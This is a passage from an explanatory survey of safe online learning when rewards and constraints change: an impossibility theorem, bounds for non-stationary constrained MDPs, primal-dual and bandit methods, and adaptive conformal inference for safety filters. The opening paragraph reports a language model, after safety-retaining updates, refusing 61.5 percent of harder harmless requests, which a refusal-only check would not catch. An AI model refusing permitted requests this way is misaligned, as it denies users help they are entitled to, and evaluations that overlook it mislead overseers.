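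Rejecting updates therefore keeps these models safe mostly by preventing them from learning. Retaining safety examples makes more updates acceptable. When stored answers and original logits were used together, both models gave fewer harmful answers at the end of all six sequences than at the start. But the test also has to include harmless requests. By the end of those sequences, Mistral refused an average of 61.5 percent of the harder harmless requests, up from 13.0 percent. SafeAnchor's check would still have passed it, because the check counts only refusals of harmful requests.

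## Rewards and limits that change without warning: an impossibility theorem

A learner that acts in the world has to commit to each choice before it sees the result. All the methods so far make up for this by assuming something about change, such as a limit on its speed, a backup controller that always works, or a pattern that continues. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves that without such assumptions, when rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee that regret and constraint violation both grow more slowly than time.

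The theorem depends on how it measures regret. It compares the learner with the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, that meets the constraint on average over the whole run. That policy may violate the constraint for a long time if it makes up for this later.

### Two futures

Suppose a machine has two modes, A and B, and its average cost over T rounds must not exceed 0. The cost could be the energy it draws from a battery, so a negative cost means the battery is charging. The first half of the run is always the same, but the second half has two possible versions.

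| Mode | First half | Second half, if A recharges | Second half, if A does not recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | reward 1, cost 1 | reward 0, cost −1 | reward 0, cost 0 |
| B | reward 0, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 0 |

Let q be the fraction of the first half in which the learner uses A. If A later recharges the battery, the best fixed policy is to use A throughout, which earns T/2 and uses no net energy. The learner earns only qT/2, so its regret is (1 − q)T/2. If A does not recharge the battery, the learner cannot recover in the second half the energy it used in the first, so the violation is qT/2.

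The learner has to choose q before the two futures differ. With q = 1/2, it has a regret of T/4 in one future or a violation of T/4 in the other, and any other q makes one of these larger. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the average q. Faster learning doesn't help either, because even a learner that found out halfway through which future it was in would already have made the choices that determine q.

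Mannor and colleagues prove the theorem with a game in which the environment responds to the learner. A bold action always earns 1, and its cost is −1 in good conditions and 1 in bad ones. A cautious action always has a cost of −1, and it earns 0 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. The environment keeps conditions bad until the learner has used the bold action in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. It then keeps conditions good for the same number of rounds as they were bad, and starts again. If the learner never becomes that cautious, conditions stay bad and the learner breaks the limit on average cost.

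At the end of each cycle, half of all rounds have been good, so always acting boldly would have met the limit and earned 1 per round. But the learner did not act boldly in at least a quarter of the rounds up to the end of the last bad stretch, which came no earlier than the halfway point. It therefore acted boldly in at most 7/8 of all rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8. This gap of at least 1/8 recurs at the end of every cycle, however long the game lasts.

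For a single constraint, a learner's best possible guarantee is the largest convex function of the environment's behavior that never exceeds the benchmark. In this game, if conditions are bad in a fraction b of the rounds, that guarantee is an average reward of 1 − b. With half the rounds bad, the learner is guaranteed 0.5, while the best fixed policy in hindsight earns 1.

### Easier benchmarks

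The two-futures example is hard only because the comparison policy can exceed the limit in early rounds and compensate later. If it had to meet the limit in every round, it would use B throughout the first half. A learner that always used B would then have no regret and no violation in either future.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a benchmark between these two, in which the comparison policy must stay within budget over every window of K rounds. With K = T, this is the benchmark in the theorem. With K below T/2, a fixed policy can't use A at all in the example, because some windows lie entirely in the first half.

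Another option is to keep the demanding benchmark but aim for only a fraction of its reward, as *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) does. The violation then grows more slowly than time, but regret against the full benchmark may still grow in proportion to time.

### Measuring the departure from a fixed environment

In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) keep the theorem's benchmark and study how performance worsens as the environment becomes less stable. Rewards and costs may change arbitrarily between the learner's T episodes. They prove that regret and violation are both of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how unstable the environment is.

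C is the larger of two totals, one for rewards and one for costs. The reward total is the sum, over all episodes, of the distance between the actual average rewards and a fixed set of reference values, chosen to make that sum as small as possible. The cost total is calculated the same way. Unlike a variation budget, which counts a change once, C counts every episode in which the environment differs from its reference values.

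This can change which of two environments looks harder. Suppose the cost of one action is 0.2 over 10,000 episodes, except for 100 consecutive episodes when it is 0.7. The variation is 1, because the cost rises by 0.5 and then falls by 0.5, and C is 100 · 0.5 = 50. If the cost instead moves permanently from 0.2 to 0.3 halfway through, the variation is only 0.1, but C is 500. A fixed benchmark suits the brief disturbance much better than the lasting change.

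C enters the algorithm through the confidence bounds. When the learner has tried an action N times in some state, it allows for an error in the estimated cost of

√(ln(2mTn/δ)/(2N)) + C/N + C/T

up to a maximum of 1, where m is the number of constraints, n is the number of state-action pairs and δ sets the accepted probability of failure. The first term covers ordinary noise. The second covers the worst case, in which all of the departure from the reference values falls on these N readings. The third covers the gap between the reference values and the true averages over the run, which define the benchmark.

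For 10,000 episodes, one constraint, 100 state-action pairs and δ = 0.01, the margins are:

| Visits N | C = 0 | C = 50 | C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 |

Costs lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 1 means the learner knows nothing. When C is T/2, the last two terms alone always add up to at least 1, so no amount of data will narrow the bounds. In the two-futures example, A's reward is 1 in one half of the run and 0 in the other, which makes C at least T/2. The bound of √T + C therefore agrees with the impossibility theorem. More generally, the bound on average violation per episode shrinks to zero if C grows more slowly than T, but not if C is a fixed share of T.

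The result comes from adding up the margins. Over T episodes, the 1/√t terms sum to about 2√T, the C/t terms to about C ln T, and the C/T terms to C. The full bound also multiplies the C term by the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs, 10,000 episodes and C = 50, that term is about 46,000 before constants, or 4.6 per episode. The theorem describes how violations grow over very long runs and is not very informative about a run of this length.

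The bound applies to hard violation, so caution in one episode doesn't offset an overshoot in another. But the measure uses each policy's expected cost, so an episode that goes over the limit by chance doesn't count if the policy meets the limit on average. Stradi and colleagues' learner also uses its margins in the opposite way to SafeOpt. If the limit is 0.5 and a policy's estimated cost is 0.6 ± 0.15, SafeOpt would exclude the policy because its cost might be 0.75, whereas this learner allows it because its cost might be 0.45. This keeps the best policy available, but the learner will try some policies that break the limit.

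The learner needs a value for C to calculate these margins. A value that is too high lets in more unsafe policies and increases violations, while one that is too low may exclude the best policy. When C is unknown, Stradi and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm, which assume C = 2, 4, 8 and so on. A run of 10,000 episodes uses 14 copies. A master algorithm uses the rewards and a penalty on violations to learn which copy to follow. Regret and violation stay of order √T + C, provided that some policy clears every average limit by some margin and the designer knows a lower bound on that margin.

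Two restrictions remain. The system's response to actions must stay fixed, so the bounds don't cover damage like the cheetah's missing leg. Large changes in the rewards also make C large, which makes the bound on violations useless even if the constraints never change. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) points out that regret and violation of order √T are possible when only the rewards change arbitrarily, and looks for bounds that worsen only as the constraints change.

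### Comparing with the best safe policy of the moment

Several other methods measure dynamic regret against a policy that may change over time but must meet the constraint at every point. Neither benchmark is always harder. In the two-futures example, the fixed policy earns T/2 when A recharges the battery, while the policy that must always be safe earns nothing. But if the best action alternates between two safe ones, the changing policy earns more than any fixed one.

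Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, allow the rewards, the constraints and the system's response all to change. Their learner restarts periodically, like the model car's, and must know the variation budgets. In addition, either the designer must supply a budget for the changes in the constraints and the response between restarts, which suits a power grid with good demand forecasts, or every episode must have a policy that satisfies the limit by a known margin. With that margin and a finite number of states and actions, regret and violation over T episodes both grow as T^(2/3) · B^(1/3), where B combines the budgets.

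*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves zero violation for sufficiently long runs, with regret of order T^(4/5) · B^(1/3), or T^(8/9) · B^(1/3) if B is unknown. The algorithm uses a slightly stricter limit than the real one, and the resulting surplus offsets earlier overshoots. "Zero violation" refers to the total after this offset, so individual episodes can still break the limit. The theorem applies only after more than 10^35 episodes, even with two states, two actions, one step per episode and a policy that clears the limit by 0.5.

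Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, obtains better rates for single choices, in which one action doesn't affect the situation for the next. The learner puts a price λ on the constraint and updates it after every round:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ · cost)

Here a positive cost means the action exceeds the limit, and a negative cost means there is slack. Each update raises λ by at least μ times the cost, so the total violation can't exceed the final λ divided by μ. λ stays bounded because Si Salem assumes that one fixed mixture of actions stays within the limit by some margin in every round. With μ proportional to 1/√T, the violation is then at most of order √T, however much the constraints change.

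| Method | Benchmark | Can caution offset violations? | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi and colleagues | Best fixed policy that meets the limits on average | No | √T + C | √T + C |
| Ding and Lavaei, with a known margin | Best safe policy in each episode | Yes | T^(2/3) · B^(1/3) | T^(2/3) · B^(1/3) |
| Wei and colleagues, with a known budget | Best safe policy in each episode | Yes | T^(4/5) · B^(1/3) | 0 for very long runs |
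| Si Salem, with known P and V | Best safe choice in each round | Yes | the smaller of √(PT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | √T |

In the last row, P is the total movement of the best choice and V is the variation budget for the reward. No method can improve on this regret rate by more than logarithmic factors. If the learner knows neither P nor V, the regret rate rises to the smaller of √P · T^(2/3) and V^(1/3) · T^(7/9), but the violation stays at √T.

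The constants are large here too. With two actions and a margin of 0.5, the proof limits the violation to roughly 20,000√T. Each round can add at most 1, so the bound is uninformative for the first 400 million rounds or so. In a simulation with 25 actions and six shifts, Si Salem's method had lower cost and less violation than a Gaussian process method with restarts. Each method ran with the best settings found in a search, so the comparison doesn't test how well the new method works without advance tuning.

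### An error rate that holds under any change

Adaptive conformal inference requires no assumption about how the data change, but it guarantees much less. It adds a margin of error to any model's predictions and controls how often the true value falls outside that margin in the long run.

It builds on conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the model's past errors. Suppose a robot predicts its distance to a pedestrian, and its predictions were off by at most 0.3 meters in 90 percent of past cases. If it now predicts 2 meters, it uses a range of 1.7 to 2.3 meters. Such a range contains the true distance about 90 percent of the time, provided the order of the data carries no information. That condition fails when the pedestrian's behavior changes.

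Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the margin after every prediction. Let α be the target error rate, say 10 percent. The learner keeps a working rate α_t and sets the margin so that it would have covered a share 1 − α_t of past errors. It then updates

α_(t+1) = α_t + η(α − err_t)

where η is the step size and err_t is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 if not. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A correct prediction raises it by 0.0005. Nine correct predictions therefore balance one miss.

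If α_t falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next prediction can't miss and α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 1, the range is empty, the next prediction must miss and α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up all the updates over T rounds gives

α_(T+1) − α₁ = η(αT − number of misses)

Since the left side is bounded, the number of misses must stay close to αT. The difference between the actual error rate and α is at most

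(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT)

With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, this is 181/T, or about 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions. The argument uses no probability model of the data, and it holds even when the robot's actions affect what it has to predict next.

### What an average rate allows

The rule doesn't limit how close together the misses can be. Starting from α_t = 0.1, it takes 23 misses to push α_t below 0. If a pedestrian starts behaving so differently that the errors keep growing, the robot can be wrong 23 times in a row, which lasts more than two seconds at ten predictions per second. After 200 correct predictions in a row, α_t rises to 0.2 and the possible run of misses grows to 45.

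A larger step size shortens these runs. With η = 0.05, starting again from α_t = 0.1, at most three misses can occur in a row. But each miss moves α_t by 0.045, and the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility with a target of 90 percent coverage. A fixed margin failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to the target as it would with independent random errors. However, they measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time. That period should contain about 50 misses, and the measured coverage would be the same if all 50 fell within ten weeks.

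A predictor can meet the target without using the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a predictor as a check on the usual measure, the long-run error rate. For a target of 90 percent, it repeatedly gives a range that contains every possible value nine times, then an empty range once. These predictions are useless even though their long-run error rate is exactly right.

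A guarantee for every prediction would avoid this problem, but it is impossible for arbitrary data. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that the predictor would essentially have to include every possible value each time. A useful guarantee at each moment therefore needs some assumption about the data, such as TVSafeOpt's limit on the rate of change.

A long-run guarantee may permit a miss before anyone has the resources to correct it. A system can instead cap the number of misses throughout the run, and *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines how much wider the ranges must then be. A natural solution is to widen the ranges when the allowance is nearly used up, but this makes the predictions less informative and doesn't guarantee that the allowed misses will fall at harmless moments.

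### Adaptive margins in control

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the update rule to decide when a safety filter should take over. A neural network estimates how safe the next action is, and an ordinary filter switches to a learned safe policy when this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. Their method, ACoFi, subtracts a margin from the estimate before comparing it with the threshold. Like the margin in Kwon and colleagues' shield, this one depends on recent errors, in this case how far the network has overestimated safety.

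In simulations of a car steering around obstacles, they added random disturbances to the speed and steering that were absent in training. Without a filter, the car spent 17.8 of about 600 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. The fixed filter reduced this to 3.4 steps and ACoFi to 2.4, averaged over 16 runs. The difference was much larger in a harder task with movable obstacles:

| Policy | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached |
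|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

In these results, the same network controls the filter and determines which steps count as unsafe. If it fails to detect a danger, neither the filter nor the score will reflect it. The guarantee has the same limitation because it concerns the network's estimates, not actual collisions. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft safety guarantee and don't assume the learned safe policy is actually safe.

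The standard update also reacts the same way to a harmless miss and a catastrophic one. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) replaces err_t with err_t · (1 + βc), where c is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how much harm counts. With α = 0.1, β = 10 and η = 0.01, a harmless miss lowers the working rate by 0.009. A miss with harm of 0.5 lowers it by 0.059, which widens the margin much faster. In the long run, the system breaks its limits in at most a fraction α of steps, and the average harm per step is at most α/β.

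They illustrate the benefit with a simulated oscillator whose dynamics change. Both rules let it leave the permitted region after a change, but the new rule recovers after one violation, while the standard rule has ten over the same period. The results for MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must climb a hill, are less favorable than they first appear:

| Update rule | Target α | Steps outside the limits | Average harm | Task score (lower is better) |
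|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 1% | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware rule is much safer, but the standard rule with a 1 percent target beats the cost-aware rule with a 10 percent target on all three measures. Much of the improvement in this test may therefore come from being more cautious overall, which a user could get by lowering α.

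Unlike the prediction guarantee, Wu and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the controller always has an action whose predicted safety exceeds the current margin, even when repeated misses have raised that margin to the largest possible error. They suggest providing a recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering, that works under worst-case uncertainty. ETSafeOpt's backup controller must meet the same requirement.
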